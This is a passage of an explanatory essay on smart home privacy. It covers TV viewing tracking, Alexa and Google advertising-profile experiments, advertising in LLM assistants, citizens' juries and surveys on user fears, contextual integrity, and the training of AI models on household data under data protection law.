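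*Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch*, from the product-testing site RTINGS.com, makes the best case for the practice, arguing that data revenue can help keep hardware prices down. The article presents the trade as defensible only if buyers understand it, and expresses doubt that most do. Guests and children who watch the TV get no discount. Buyers who turn ACR off keep the discount, so the maker has a reason to leave it on by default and little reason to advertise the switch. According to Anselmi and colleagues, viewers often have to search through several menus to opt out, and there is no universal off switch.

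TV makers are also interested in what people watch through other devices. heise online's *Surveillance* mentions a patent application for a technique for inserting advertisements into the picture from devices plugged into the HDMI socket, such as games consoles and laptops.

Amazon has a financial motive for advertising through Alexa. It initially sold Echo speakers very cheaply and lost more than US$25 billion on the project between 2017 and 2021, AIhub reports. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has told investors that advertising in conversations with Alexa+ could help people discover products and serve "as a lever to drive revenue", according to Straight Arrow News' *Amazon’s CEO says ads could soon be coming to Alexa+ conversations*.

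### An invented example: finding households that expect a baby

The figures in this example are made up, but the arithmetic applies to any attempt to find a rare trait. A company has data on 100,000 households, 2% of which are expecting a baby. Its classifier, a program that labels each household as expecting or not, correctly flags 80% of the expecting households and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

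| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting a baby | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Not expecting | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 6,500 flags are right, or about 25%. Households without a pregnancy outnumber those with one by 49 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them produces more false flags than there are pregnancies, even though the classifier is not especially bad. If the company cut that rate to 1%, there would still be 980 false flags, and 38% of all flags would be wrong.

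A pram seller may find this list valuable. It would have to advertise to 50 random households to reach one that expects a baby, but to only about four on the flagged list. It could therefore pay twelve times as much per showing without spending more per expectant household. A wrong flag wastes one advertisement, and the classifier's owner is paid either way, so nobody in the business has much reason to correct a particular household's label.

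Some of the 4,900 wrongly flagged households will include a woman who has recently miscarried or a couple whose fertility treatment has failed, and they may see pram advertisements for weeks. The 1,600 correct flags can also do harm by revealing a pregnancy, as in the Working Party's department-store example.

The label also tends to be stored without the probability that it is correct, so "expecting a baby" looks the same in a file whether the guess was good or bad. If the company later let a landlord, an insurer or an employer use the list, a label that is wrong three times in four would affect decisions that matter far more than which advertisement to show. Apart from secrecy, one reason for purpose limitation is that inferred data can be accurate enough for their original purpose but much too inaccurate for another.

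### What leaves the house

Outside researchers can't inspect the companies' servers, but they can record the traffic from a device, ask a company for the data it holds on an account, and examine the advertisements shown afterward.

Anselmi and colleagues recorded the network traffic of Samsung and LG televisions in the UK and California. They ran each television for an hour at a time in six situations: idle on the home page, showing broadcast television, showing the maker's own free streaming channels, showing Netflix or YouTube, displaying a laptop or games console through HDMI, and mirroring a phone or laptop. They repeated the tests with the viewer logged in and logged out, and with the tracking options accepted and refused. Because the traffic was encrypted, they could see its destination, timing and volume but not its content. They picked out servers with "acr" in their names and checked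 that the televisions contacted them regularly and stopped after the researchers opted out.

In Britain, with tracking accepted, the LG set exchanged about 4,760 kilobytes with its ACR server while showing broadcast television, about 4,300 while serving as an HDMI display for another device, and only about 265 when idle or showing Netflix or YouTube. Traffic with Samsung's main ACR server followed the same pattern, at about 441 kilobytes for broadcast television, 205 for HDMI and fewer than 10 for the streaming apps. The HDMI result is probably the most surprising, because a person who uses a television purely as a monitor might reasonably expect the maker not to track what it shows. The researchers suggest that contracts or copyright explain the low traffic during Netflix.

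The makers' free streaming channels produced little ACR traffic in Britain, but in the United States they produced about as much as broadcast television. Different agreements with the channels' owners may explain this. The researchers also mention the difference in data protection law as a possible explanation, but which one is right can't be determined from the traffic data.

All contact with the ACR servers stopped in both countries after the researchers opted out of tracking, which meant changing eleven settings on the LG set and six on the Samsung. This is good evidence that the controls work as promised, at least on those sets in 2024. It does not show what happens to data the maker already has, and the researchers did not test whether ACR changed the advertisements a household saw. The best evidence on that point is the makers' own marketing, since both Samsung and LG offer advertisers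 audience segments.

Traffic is less informative for smart speakers. Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2023), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, tested 450 Alexa skills, the apps that outside developers write for the speaker. Of these, 446 contacted Amazon's servers, 31 contacted third parties and two contacted the developer's own servers. The third parties included Megaphone and Podtrac, which specialise in audio advertising and tracking. Six skills contacted advertising or tracking services although they played no advertisements and were not streaming skills, the kind that Amazon allows to carry them. Only 188 of the 450 had a working link to a privacy policy, and 129 of those policies mentioned neither Alexa nor Amazon. Because Amazon's servers handle nearly every request, recorded traffic cannot show most of what happens to the data.

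### The labels companies attach

Data protection law gives people a right to see the data that a company holds about them, and researchers have used this right to study the profiles companies build. *Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues, 2024) compared Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri in 1,171 experiments with 24,530 questions over 20 months. The researchers opened new accounts, using a different phone number for each account on a platform, and gave each account a persona, an invented user with a single trait such as being married or liking pet products. They played questions recorded in one researcher's voice, waited up to four weeks and looked up the labels the company had attached to each account. The main round, in summer 2024, used ten accounts for each persona.

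With Alexa, whether a request produced advertising labels depended on its type. General questions about fashion, toys or books produced none. Commands, such as adding something to a shopping list or buying it, produced the expected label on every account for all seven interests, after 7.7 days on average. Equivalent actions on Amazon's website gave the same result at about the same speed. On this evidence, Amazon treated voice commands as another way of shopping. Apple's records showed no labels from Siri, though its privacy policy does not rule them out.

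Google's results were much messier. The researchers first left 200 new accounts unused for a week. Google still labelled 195 as homeowners, 195 as having no children, 195 as working for a large employer and 194 as having a moderately high income. The researchers suspect that Google may guess these traits from signals such as the location of the internet address.

They then compared asking the assistant questions with typing the same questions into a browser. The table gives the share of accounts that ended up with the intended label, out of ten accounts for voice and five for the web.

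| Intended label | By voice | On the web |
|---|---|---|
| Renter | 80% | 100% |
| Married | 70% | 80% |
| Advanced degree | 50% | 60% |
| Single | 30% | 60% |
| In a relationship | 10% | 60% |
| Attending college | 0% | 60% |
| High school diploma | 0% | 20% |

Across these seven labels, the success rate averages 34% for voice and 63% for the web. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues give 48% for voice because they leave out the two zeros. Labels took 18 days to appear after voice questions and about two after web searches. With so few accounts, a single one can move a result by 10 or 20 percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. The "renter" result is solid, however, because none of the 200 idle accounts had that label. Income and parenthood stayed at Google's starting guess whatever the persona asked. For four labels that the researchers had also tested in spring 2023, the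 success rate for voice fell from 80% to about 25%. The service had evidently changed between the two rounds, and it may well have changed again.

These findings cast doubt on an earlier, more alarming claim that Google profiles people by the sound of their voices. In *From Speech to Data*, Ma and Chen (2024) built personas by having a program search the web. They then gave Google speakers neutral commands, such as setting a timer, in a synthetic voice of the opposite sex to the persona. After about 50 commands, some of the eight categories in Google's advertising settings had changed, in some cases five of them. One profile's income went from "moderately high" to "high" and its education from a high school diploma to a bachelor's degree.

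Ma and Chen conclude that Google uses the voice recordings for profiling, but their evidence doesn't really support this. They describe no comparison account with the same browsing history and no voice commands, so the changes could be a delayed effect of the browsing. The 200 idle accounts show that Google assigns several of these labels to people it knows nothing about. Gender, the category that voice should affect most, did not change when the researchers switched to a voice of the opposite sex. They used three speakers and a handful of profiles, and they acknowledge that the sample is small. Their result about the words spoken is more convincing. After ten commands in a female voice, with wording that suggested a well-paid man in finance, a new profile acquired the labels "finance" and "female", though this was also a single account.

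Labels obtained in this way are a minimum, because a company may hold inferences that it does not disclose, or disclose them under a heading nobody checked. Iqbal and colleagues asked Amazon three times for the data on their own test accounts. For some accounts, Amazon returned interests that matched the skills used, such as fashion and beauty for the account that had used fashion skills. For others, it returned nothing. It also labelled a health and fitness account as interested in home improvement tools.

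### From labels to advertisements

Iqbal and colleagues tested whether what people say to a speaker affects the advertising they see. They set up ten Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and internet address, and gave nine of them an invented interest each, such as dating, pets or religion. On those nine, the researchers installed the 50 most-reviewed skills in the matching category and played the sample requests that the developers suggest. The tenth speaker, the control, got no skills and no requests. Browsers logged in to each account then visited the same 200 websites at the same time. All the sites used header bidding, a system in which advertisers' bids pass through the visitor's browser, where researchers can record them.

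Installing the skills made no visible difference to the bids in six rounds of visits. In 25 more rounds after the requests, the median bid for every interest was higher than the control's, from about twice as high for health and fitness to about five times as high for pets. The difference was statistically significant for six of the nine interests after correcting for nine comparisons, and the effect was moderate.

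Two to five times higher is a fairer summary of the bids than the "up to 30 times" for which the study became known. The larger figure compares the highest bids for the health and fitness account with the control's average, and health and fitness was one of the three interests for which the overall difference was not significant.

The advertisements themselves were weaker evidence. The browsers received 20,210, and the researchers examined by hand the 334 from Amazon or from companies whose skills they had installed. None of the skill companies' advertisements went only to the matching account. Of the 255 from Amazon, ten went to only one account and were plainly related to its interest. The health and fitness account saw a dehumidifier seven times and essential oils once, and the smart home account saw vacuum cleaner products twice. The religion account saw a Kindle 14 times, but that is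 not evidence of targeting.

The design has two weaknesses. The control speaker had been inactive, so the higher bids may partly reflect activity on the other accounts rather than advertisers' knowledge of their interests. Each interest also had only one account, so the 25 rounds of visits were repeated observations of the same invented person. The accounts did not differ before the requests, which makes a coincidence less likely, but several accounts per interest would have been more convincing.

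The researchers also looked for signs that Amazon shares what it learns. They found that 41 advertisers sent their cookie identifiers to Amazon and exchanged identifiers with 247 other firms, but Amazon sent out none of its own. The 41 bid more on average than other advertisers for most of the interests, which could mean that Amazon had shared information with them. But their average bid was also three times that of other advertisers for the control account, which had never made a request. The study is much better evidence that Amazon used the interactions itself than that it shared them.

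Amazon disputed the study when a preliminary version appeared in 2022, saying it was based on "inaccurate inferences or speculation", 9to5Mac reported. But its spokesperson Lauren Raemhild confirmed the main point, according to Telangana Today, which quoted The Verge. She said that if a customer orders paper towels or plays a song through Alexa, Amazon may use the record of that purchase or song to help choose the ads it shows on its own site and elsewhere.

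The disagreement is partly over what counts as voice data. Amazon distinguishes the recording from the record of what the customer did. Iqbal and colleagues studied the record of interactions, and they accept that Amazon does not use the audio directly for advertising, although it holds a patent on doing so. The distinction may not reassure customers. When they delete the recording and transcript of a request, Amazon may keep a record of the products they searched for and the actions Alexa took, which are the data an advertiser would want.

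At the time of the experiment, Amazon's privacy pages for Alexa did not mention that it used these interactions to choose advertisements. Amazon added this disclosure after the preliminary version of the paper came out. The experiment took place in the United States, outside the GDPR's reach, but under the GDPR a notice added later could not have covered earlier requests. An outside test like this can expose a secondary use that the notice left out, but it can't prove which of the company's systems used the data or who decided to use it.

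Amazon currently says that even a request for recipes, which is neither a purchase nor an item on a list, may influence advertising. This goes further than the 2024 experiments found. The setting that turns off interest-based ads on Alexa does not cover Amazon Music or Fire TV, even when someone uses them through Alexa. Skill developers and radio providers receive an advertising ID, a code that differs for each developer and each device. Customers can tell them not to use it for profiling, but developers still receive it for purposes such as detecting fraud, and Amazon leaves it to them to honour the request.

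When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried the main opt-outs, they appeared to work. Amazon's recommendations page showed generic advertisements for the four weeks the researchers monitored it. Google's labels reverted to "not enough info" and stayed that way for four weeks after the researchers turned personalisation back on. Google also lets people correct individual labels, whereas Amazon's customers can remove one only by opting out altogether.

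### Assistants built on large language models

All these experiments on speakers predate the wide release of assistants such as Alexa+ and Gemini, which run on large language models. The new assistants encourage longer conversations, which contain more information to infer from. Inference has also become cheaper. *When Ads Become Profiles* cites research in which language models deduced personal attributes from online posts much faster and more cheaply than human analysts could.

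Amazon now places advertisements in conversations with Alexa+. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) describes a customer who asks Alexa+ to show mirrorless cameras, gets a sponsored product among the results, and can ask about it or add it to the basket by voice. Advertisers that already run sponsored campaigns take part automatically. Amazon Ads values a request for the best lamp for a child's room because it contains "intent, context, and preference".

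Answering a question about lamps with an advertisement for a lamp needs no profile. Shops have always done this, and the purpose is close to the customer's own. But the same request also reveals that there is a child in the house, and Amazon Ads tells advertisers that it draws on "trillions of signals across shopping, browsing, and purchasing". The customer hears one answer and can't easily tell whether it includes a product because of the question, last month's shopping or a paid placement. Amazon can also track the customer from the advertisement to the purchase, since it owns both the assistant and the shop.

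Google, by contrast, says that chats in its Gemini apps "are not being used to show you ads", according to Kenney (2026) in *Your Google Gemini Data Is Being Used For A Lot More*. Kenney is sceptical, partly because Google reportedly plans to bring advertisements to Gemini, but Google could show advertisements there without using the chats to select them. No outside test has established whether Google keeps this promise. The promise is also about Gemini chats, so it does not by itself cover everything that a Google speaker or thermostat records.

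The recent audits concern browsers and websites. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) tested AI assistants added to browsers by checking whether their answers reflected the user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests. After a series of searches, the answers from one assistant, Sider, reflected all five. They also reflected two of the five in the control condition, so some matches may have been guesses. The test measured whether an assistant builds a profile and adapts its answers to it, so a positive result does not mean that an advertiser was involved.

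In *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Muhammad Jazlan and three colleagues at the University of California, Davis, sent the same test prompt to 20 AI chatbots and recorded the network traffic in normal and private modes. According to PPC Land's *Your AI chatbot may be sharing your prompts with ad networks*, 17 of the 20 shared information with at least one third party in a single ordinary chat, and three sent the readable text of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay a visitor's session. Session replay is used to study how people use a website, so the finding shows that conversations reach outside firms but not that anyone used them to choose advertisements.

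The Echo experiment would be harder to repeat on Alexa+. Iqbal and colleagues could record bids because web advertising passes them through the visitor's browser. When an advertisement is part of a spoken answer, Amazon can choose it on its own servers, and there may be no bid for an outsider to see. Researchers could still ask the same question from many accounts with different histories and compare the products Alexa+ recommends.

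## What users fear and why

Owners of household devices rarely see the labels and bids that researchers have recorded. Their worries come from news stories, guesswork and the adverts they see, and they can easily confuse one worry with another. Somebody who complains that a smart speaker is "spying" may mean that Amazon draws conclusions from the shopping list, or that a hacker has broken into the device. Purpose limitation restricts the conclusions Amazon may draw, but it does very little about hackers.

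### Secondary use or security

Users' fears can be divided into those about security and those about what the company itself chooses to do with the data, which is usually a matter of secondary use. Only the second kind would remain if no outsider ever broke into a company's servers and no employee ever opened a file without permission.

Better security would not remove users' fears of being profiled and targeted with adverts, because companies do these things deliberately.

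The fear of being judged by an insurer or an employer can be about secondary use or about security. An insurer might get a householder's sleep data because a company sold it, which is a secondary use, or because it leaked, which is a security failure. The householder may pay a higher premium in either case.

Whether staff listening to recordings counts as a secondary use depends on why they listen. When a company assigns reviewers to check whether the software understood a request, European regulators treat the review as a separate purpose that needs consent. An employee who looks up a former partner's recordings is a security problem rather than a secondary use.

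The exposure of children and guests fits the division least well. A doorbell that films a courier may be doing what its owner bought it for. The courier's complaint is that nobody asked permission, and it becomes a complaint about secondary use only when the company or the owner uses the footage for something else.

### What the juries and interviews found

In February 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), held a citizens' jury on connected products. Organisers of such juries brief ordinary people on a subject and then ask for their recommendations. The ICO's *Citizen Jury on Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), prepared by the agency Impact Research, reports that 22 people attended two online workshops of two hours each. Recruiters excluded anyone who claimed to be an expert on data security or privacy. On average the jurors had three or four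 connected products at home.

Before the first workshop, the jurors sent photographs of their devices over WhatsApp and explained what they liked and disliked about them. They praised the convenience and the remote controls, and some complained that products from different makers worked badly together. Hardly anyone mentioned privacy, and only one of the 22 raised a security concern and had done something about it. When asked about companies collecting their information, many said they were comfortable with it, though some disliked the idea of doorbells filming people without their knowledge.

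The organisers polled the jurors at the start and end of each workshop. Over the four polls, the jurors' rating of their own knowledge rose slightly and their trust in the companies fell. By the end they thought the products collected too much data. For advertising, they wanted a prominent, stand-alone control to opt in, and a clear explanation of how companies use the most sensitive data (health readings, location and finances). One juror over 55 asked why it was always the customer who had to unsubscribe. The jurors did not seem to know that the law already required an opt-in.

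Andrew Laughlin, a researcher at the consumer group Which?, briefed the jury in short videos he produced with the ICO and Impact Research. The organisers wanted a balanced account, but the transcripts lean towards caution. In the video on profiling, Laughlin explains that a television can recommend better programmes if it knows the family, then invites jurors to imagine marketers using the same information and asks, "how would you feel about that?" In the video on security, he says that Which? often finds products that fail to keep hackers out. The agenda had no speaker from a manufacturer. The ICO also wrote the ten proposals that the jury discussed in the second workshop, one of which would require manufacturers to ask for consent before sharing or selling information for advertising.

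The opt-in was partly the regulator's idea, which the jurors endorsed and made more demanding. The fall in their trust is weak evidence of what a well-informed public would think, because they heard mainly from one side and no comparison group met without the briefing. Four hours of talking about privacy might lower anyone's trust a little. The jurors' lack of worry at the outset is a more reliable finding because nobody had briefed them yet, although a task about likes and dislikes does not encourage people to think about data.

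The ICO's next exercise, *Citizens' Juries on New Routes to Viable Online Advertising* (2025), used different people to brief the jurors. Thirty-two people met for six hours in Glasgow, Cardiff and Middlesbrough in July 2025. An advertising manager from the publisher Immediate Media and an ethics officer from the advertising group Omnicom explained how adverts pay for free content, and took questions. If the earlier result had depended entirely on who briefed the jurors, this group might have ended up fairly relaxed about advertising.

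They thought an advert that matched the page somebody was reading needed no consent, and that a shop could broadly use a customer's purchases on its own site to choose what to show there. But they agreed that tracking people from one website to another, or passing their data to third parties for advertising, always required consent. They were content for companies to count views and clicks in aggregate if the companies used the figures only to measure adverts, which is effectively purpose limitation.

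The comparison with 2024 is imperfect because these juries discussed websites and apps, not speakers and thermostats, and started out more hostile. Of the 35 people who did the preparatory tasks, 20 felt uncomfortable with adverts that seemed to draw on information about them, and only three felt comfortable. Still, after a briefing from the industry, the juries continued to want consent for data moving from one company to another, so the 2024 jury's opt-in probably wasn't just a result of hearing from Which?.

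Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, went further in avoiding leading questions. In March and April 2024 they interviewed 19 Americans about home robots that talk, recognise people and move around. All had owned a smart home device and used an AI chatbot. The researchers combined the features of five robots on sale, including Amazon's Astro, into one specification and told the interviewees that a company wanted opinions on it. They asked about comfort and concerns in general, but did not mention privacy or security until the last part of the interview.

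Almost all the interviewees raised privacy or security unprompted, unlike the British jurors. A camera that follows people around the house may be easier to worry about than a thermostat they have owned for years. Their concern also depended on who would use the robot. Most worried little or not at all about buying one for themselves, but most worried about one for a child. One mother thought of her daughter getting changed in front of it. When they imagined sharing a robot, about half feared that other household members could access their data. A few disliked the idea of inferred data, including a woman who found it "a little bit creepy" that Google knew things she had never told it.

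These exercises involved 22, 32 and 19 people, too few to measure how common a fear is. They are better for learning how people reason when they have time to think, and participants often considered who receives the data and for what purpose.

### Why the same recording can be acceptable or wrong

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains this reasoning. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Five things describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about (the subject), the type of information (the attribute), and the condition under which it passes (the transmission principle). Changing any of them may break a norm.

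Suppose a bedside display records a cough at night. The display is the sender, the sleeper is the subject and the cough is the attribute. Few people would object if the recipient were the sleeper's own app and the condition were that it reports on the night's sleep. They would probably also accept a doctor receiving the recording in confidence. Many people would feel wronged if the recipient were a company selling cough syrup and the condition were that it may use the same recording for advertising.

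Purpose limitation overlaps with much of the theory, because the purpose is often part of the condition. The theory is wider, since a new recipient can break a norm even if the purpose stays the same. It also explains a distinction the 2025 jurors drew. One was happy to see gluten-free products on a supermarket's website but would have felt followed if they had then appeared on YouTube.

Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, based a survey on the theory. They combined lists of devices, recipients, types of information and conditions, then removed combinations that made no sense, such as a refrigerator sending its owner's heart rate, which left 3,840 flows. They recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and used the answers of 1,731 who passed an attention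 check. Each participant rated 82 flows from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). The table gives the average scores for five of the conditions, and the range from the recipient people liked least to the one they liked most.

| Condition on the flow | Average score, by recipient |
|---|---|
| The owner has consented | 0.58 to 1.38 |
| In an emergency | −0.33 to 0.86 |
| The owner is notified | −0.82 to 0.40 |
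| The recipient stores the information indefinitely | −1.53 to −0.87 |
| The recipient uses it for advertising | −1.51 to −1.24 |

People rated flows for advertising poorly whoever received the information. They rated a flow lower when told that it was for advertising, or that the information would be stored indefinitely, than when given no condition. No other condition lowered ratings in this way. A clause in the privacy policy raised scores a little, but they stayed below zero for nearly every recipient.

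Telling people that the information was anonymous or that it would earn them a price discount, as companies like to do, changed the score significantly in fewer than 10% of comparisons. The discount result weakens television makers' best defence of viewing data, which is that it keeps prices down.

The device and the type of information mattered much less than the recipient and the condition. Averages for pairs of device and information ranged from −0.87 to −0.23, while those for pairs of recipient and condition ranged from −1.53 to 1.38. This fits contextual integrity well, but the study's design probably exaggerates the contrast. Each participant saw only one device sending one type of information, so nobody compared a camera with a thermostat, for example. But each participant saw all the recipients and conditions together in grids, which encourages people to rank them against each other.

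The survey is eight years old, and its participants were younger and better educated than the American public. About 36% owned a smart home device, and these owners were slightly more tolerant, by up to 0.17 points on a scale spanning four points. Ownership did not change which conditions were rated acceptable.

Recent national polls have better samples but less specific questions. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that about a third of American adults have a smart speaker, while smaller shares have a doorbell or thermostat with AI features. Pew's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026) reports that in the same February survey, 71% thought more use of AI would make their personal information less secure and 3% thought it would make that information more secure. "Secure" could refer to protection from hackers or from advertisers,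 so the figure shows widespread unease but not what people are uneasy about.

Contextual integrity works less well when people disagree about what the setting is. A customer who adds nappies to a list by voice may see this as a private remark in a kitchen. Amazon can reply that it is shopping, and that shops have always remembered what people buy. The theory gives some guidance, because its test is whether a new flow of information serves the aims and values of the setting, not only whether people have got used to it. Surveys can't settle that, because they record what people accept now, which may be the result of years of companies doing as they liked.

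### Do people misunderstand the technology?

A rival explanation is that people fear these devices because they don't know how they work. One example is the belief that devices listen constantly to choose adverts. YouGov's *Three in five smartphone owners say it's likely that their device is actively listening to them without being prompted* reports a 2021 British poll in which 31% of smartphone owners thought this very likely and 30% fairly likely. YouGov also reported a survey of 5,000 consumers in several countries by the marketing firm Selligent, in which more than half believed that assistants such as Siri and Alexa listen without their consent.

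The belief that phones listen to people comes from everyday experience. Two thirds of Britons told YouGov they had seen an online advert for a product after talking about it in person. Only 22% attributed this to eavesdropping, while 39% blamed their browsing history or other personal data. Many people evidently think a phone could be listening but don't think that explains the adverts.

The 39% have the better explanation. Muir's column *No, your phone isn't listening to you* points to apps that sell what they learn from a phone, and to the internet address that people in one home share. If one person looks up tents after a conversation about camping, the other may get the advert. People also talk about things they have recently been looking at, so the conversation and the advert can have the same cause. Some matches are also coincidence. To use invented figures, if somebody sees 100 adverts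 a day and each has a one-in-500 chance of matching something they talked about, they would see a match every five days on average, even with every microphone in the house unplugged. They would also remember the matches better than the misses.

If the wake word works as Amazon describes, smart speakers don't stream audio constantly. A speaker that did would send a steady volume of data, which researchers could notice even if the content was encrypted. A device that searched speech for keywords itself and sent out a few words of text would be harder to catch, so researchers can't use traffic alone to rule out every version of the theory that speakers secretly listen.

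The belief that household devices listen for advertisers has some basis. Accidental activations of Alexa send private conversations to Amazon. Televisions with automatic content recognition (ACR) sometimes sample sound as well as the picture, though only to identify programmes, not to follow conversations. Someone who suspects that a device in the living room samples sound for advertisers may therefore be right about the television, though wrong about the phone.

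People tend to keep believing that companies target adverts from audio even after they hear a better explanation. Abu Dayeh, Al Attiyah and colleagues surveyed 35 people for *More Than Just Data*, and 63% held this belief. The researchers then offered other explanations, but technical and legal clarifications had only limited success.

If these fears came mainly from ignorance, accurate information should reduce them. The 2024 jury became more worried after being informed, but its information came from a consumer group. For *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (2026), Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues used a plainer briefing, showing 132 American owners of smart speakers, televisions or cameras a report of their device's network traffic. The report was made up, as the researchers told participants afterwards, and came in two versions.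 Both showed the same traffic with the manufacturer, but one showed 90 kilobytes uploaded to advertising companies and the other 1.2 megabytes, about 13 times as much.

The amount of advertising traffic shown in the report made no significant difference to average satisfaction or to concern about data collection. In their own words, 60% of those who saw the high figure and 58.5% of those who saw the low one said the report matched what they expected. The low figure pleasantly surprised 16 of 65 people. Distrust was more common among those who saw the high figure, at 18.5% against 10.8%, but the difference was five people. Most owners in this experiment already assumed that their devices communicated with advertisers.

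Some users do misunderstand what happens to their data, and they both underestimate and overestimate the risks. In a laboratory study by Al-Ameen and colleagues, cited by Khatun and colleagues, about 30% of users thought their devices collected no personal details such as names, when they did, and 58% thought a device's maker kept their data for ever, when it deleted them after a time. One of the robot interviewees assumed that the US health privacy law, HIPAA, would protect what a home robot recorded about her, which is true only if a body such as a hospital or insurer provides the robot. That kind of error makes people less afraid than they should be. So ignorance explains the form some fears take, especially the microphone theory, but it can't explain why people who understand what is happening still object.

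### Do people care as much as they say?

The other rival explanation is that people care less about privacy than they say. They tell researchers that it matters to them and then buy the speaker anyway, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. A good deal of evidence supports this explanation. Many of the robot interviewees listed serious concerns and still wanted a robot. In the Selligent survey, 59% had not reduced their use of social media despite their worries. Very few of the 2024 jurors had tried to withdraw consent from a connected product, and only a handful had asked for their data. Some doubted they would look up which companies received their information, even if manufacturers had to publish it.

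Some people accept data collection they fear because they are resigned to it. One interviewee in the robot study said it would be "terrifying" to learn what companies know about her, but treated it as "part of the social contract that we have with all these companies". In the traffic experiment, 15 people said the report matched their expectations because they saw data sharing as normal or unavoidable, and one complained that "we are almost never given a choice". Buying a device is poor evidence that someone approves of its data practices if they think every brand does the same.

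Under contextual integrity, using data to run a smart speaker and using it for advertising are separate flows, so a person can consistently want one without the other. Shops sell the two together, so buying the speaker shows only that the buyer thought the bundle was worth having. A fair test of whether people accept the advertising would let them refuse it and keep the speaker.

Khatun and colleagues came close to that test by letting participants mark the traffic they would want to block. Among the 132 participants, concern about data collection was the strongest predictor of wanting to block traffic. Wanting to keep the device was instead significantly predicted by confidence in using it and by satisfaction, measured as whether its benefits outweighed the privacy risks. Worried participants acted on their concern when they had a control for it, but decided whether to keep the device on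 other grounds.

The evidence is about intentions, because nobody's traffic was blocked. The result also differed in a smaller study by the same team, in which 35 people installed a tool called IoT Inspector and looked at real traffic from their own homes. In that study, satisfaction predicted the wish to block traffic, but general privacy concern did not. The 35 were unpaid volunteers from a waiting list, 152 people had begun the study, and the researchers measured each attitude with a single question. The participants might also have hesitated to block traffic that a device could need to work.

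These replies don't fully resolve the paradox. People make less effort to protect their privacy than their stated concern suggests, and a company that hides a setting behind several menus can count on that. An experiment that sold the same television with and without the collection of viewing data, at different prices, would measure how much people care better than a survey. The gap between words and behaviour is weak evidence that nobody minds, but it is a reason to pay attention to default settings, since so few people change them.

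### Which fears the evidence bears out

The fears of profiling and targeted advertising have the best support, from the experiments with Alexa and from Amazon's statements. Support for the fear that companies know everything is much weaker, because the labels they assign to users are often wrong or simply defaults. A household can reasonably object to a bad guess about its income or health, but that is a different complaint from saying that companies know everything about it.

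Users also have good reason to fear that staff hear their recordings. The chance that anyone hears a particular recording is low if Amazon's reviewers sample as few as the company says, but outsiders cannot check that claim. A recording that began by accident may also be the one its owner would least want reviewed.

None of the tests caught a manufacturer passing household data to an insurer or an employer. That is weak reassurance, since outsiders can't see what companies' servers send each other. Users' fears tend to be vague. One person interviewed about robots wondered whether information the robot held "can be used against me in any way", and the youngest group on the 2024 jury wanted extra protection for information that others could use to discriminate. The 2025 jurors were warier of companies grouping shoppers by diabetes than by vegetarianism, which is sensible because a diabetes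 label would do more damage if it reached the wrong organization.

Children and guests are exposed, and the person they have to fear may be the device's owner rather than its maker. Some of the 2024 jurors mentioned partners who use connected products to control each other, for example by checking when they come and go. The owner can also be an employer. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) examines smart homes in Jordan, where most domestic workers are migrant women whose right to stay depends on their employer. It combines a reanalysis of 30 interviews from 2022 with 28 new interviews from 2025, after the country's 2023 data protection law. Awareness of privacy had risen, but it is unclear how the law applies inside a private home, and households that used to justify their monitoring as security now also presented it as legal. The workers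 had not bought the devices and had agreed to very little, and many could not risk objecting.

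## Training AI models on household data as a new purpose

A company needs facts about a particular household to profile it, but not to train an AI model. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model over a very large set of examples until its output is close enough to the right answer. A company that trains a speech recogniser on kitchen recordings doesn't care who is cooking. It wants thousands of voices recorded over the noise of thousands of extractor fans. Nobody is labelled or shown different adverts as a result. Still, the person who asked for a recipe did not ask for this use of the recording, even if it looks harmless compared with advertising. Whether training counts as a new purpose depends mostly on what the company is building and for whom.

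### From repairing a fault to building another product

Suppose a robot vacuum with a camera keeps driving over phone chargers. The maker could use pictures of its customers' floors in at least four ways. The last column predicts how the five compatibility factors would apply to each use, because the law is not settled.

| What the maker does with the pictures | Who benefits | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
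| Studies one customer's failed runs to find a bug | That customer, soon | Part of the service, or closely linked to it |
| Adds cable pictures from many homes to the training data for the same obstacle detector | Every owner of that vacuum | A separate purpose, with a good argument that it is compatible |
| Trains a general vision model for products it has yet to design | The company, and perhaps some customers later | A new purpose with a weak link to the old one |
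| Trains a model that it sells to a maker of warehouse robots | Other companies | A new purpose, and almost certainly incompatible |

The bug fix resembles Digi's test database, which the Court of Justice accepted in principle. Training the same detector is close to fixing a bug, but the customer's vacuum would still clean the floor without training on that customer's pictures. For that reason, the EDPB's 2019 guidelines on contracts for online services do not treat improving a service as generally necessary to perform the contract. Its guidelines on voice assistants likewise treat answering a request and improving the model as separate purposes. An exception is when a device learns from a household for that household's own benefit, as when it trains on their speech to provide a voice ID feature they switched on.

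Purpose specification is hardest for general models. The Working Party wanted a purpose to be detailed enough to show which uses it excludes, but general models are attractive because they exclude very few uses. A company can describe the training run exactly, including the number of images and the architecture, but be unable to say what the resulting model will do.

If the maker told buyers from the start that it would train its obstacle detector on their pictures, training is one of the original purposes and the compatibility test does not apply, though the maker still needs a legal basis. Adding this purpose to its privacy notice later would not cover the pictures it had already collected.

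### Speakers, vacuums, humanoids and heart sensors

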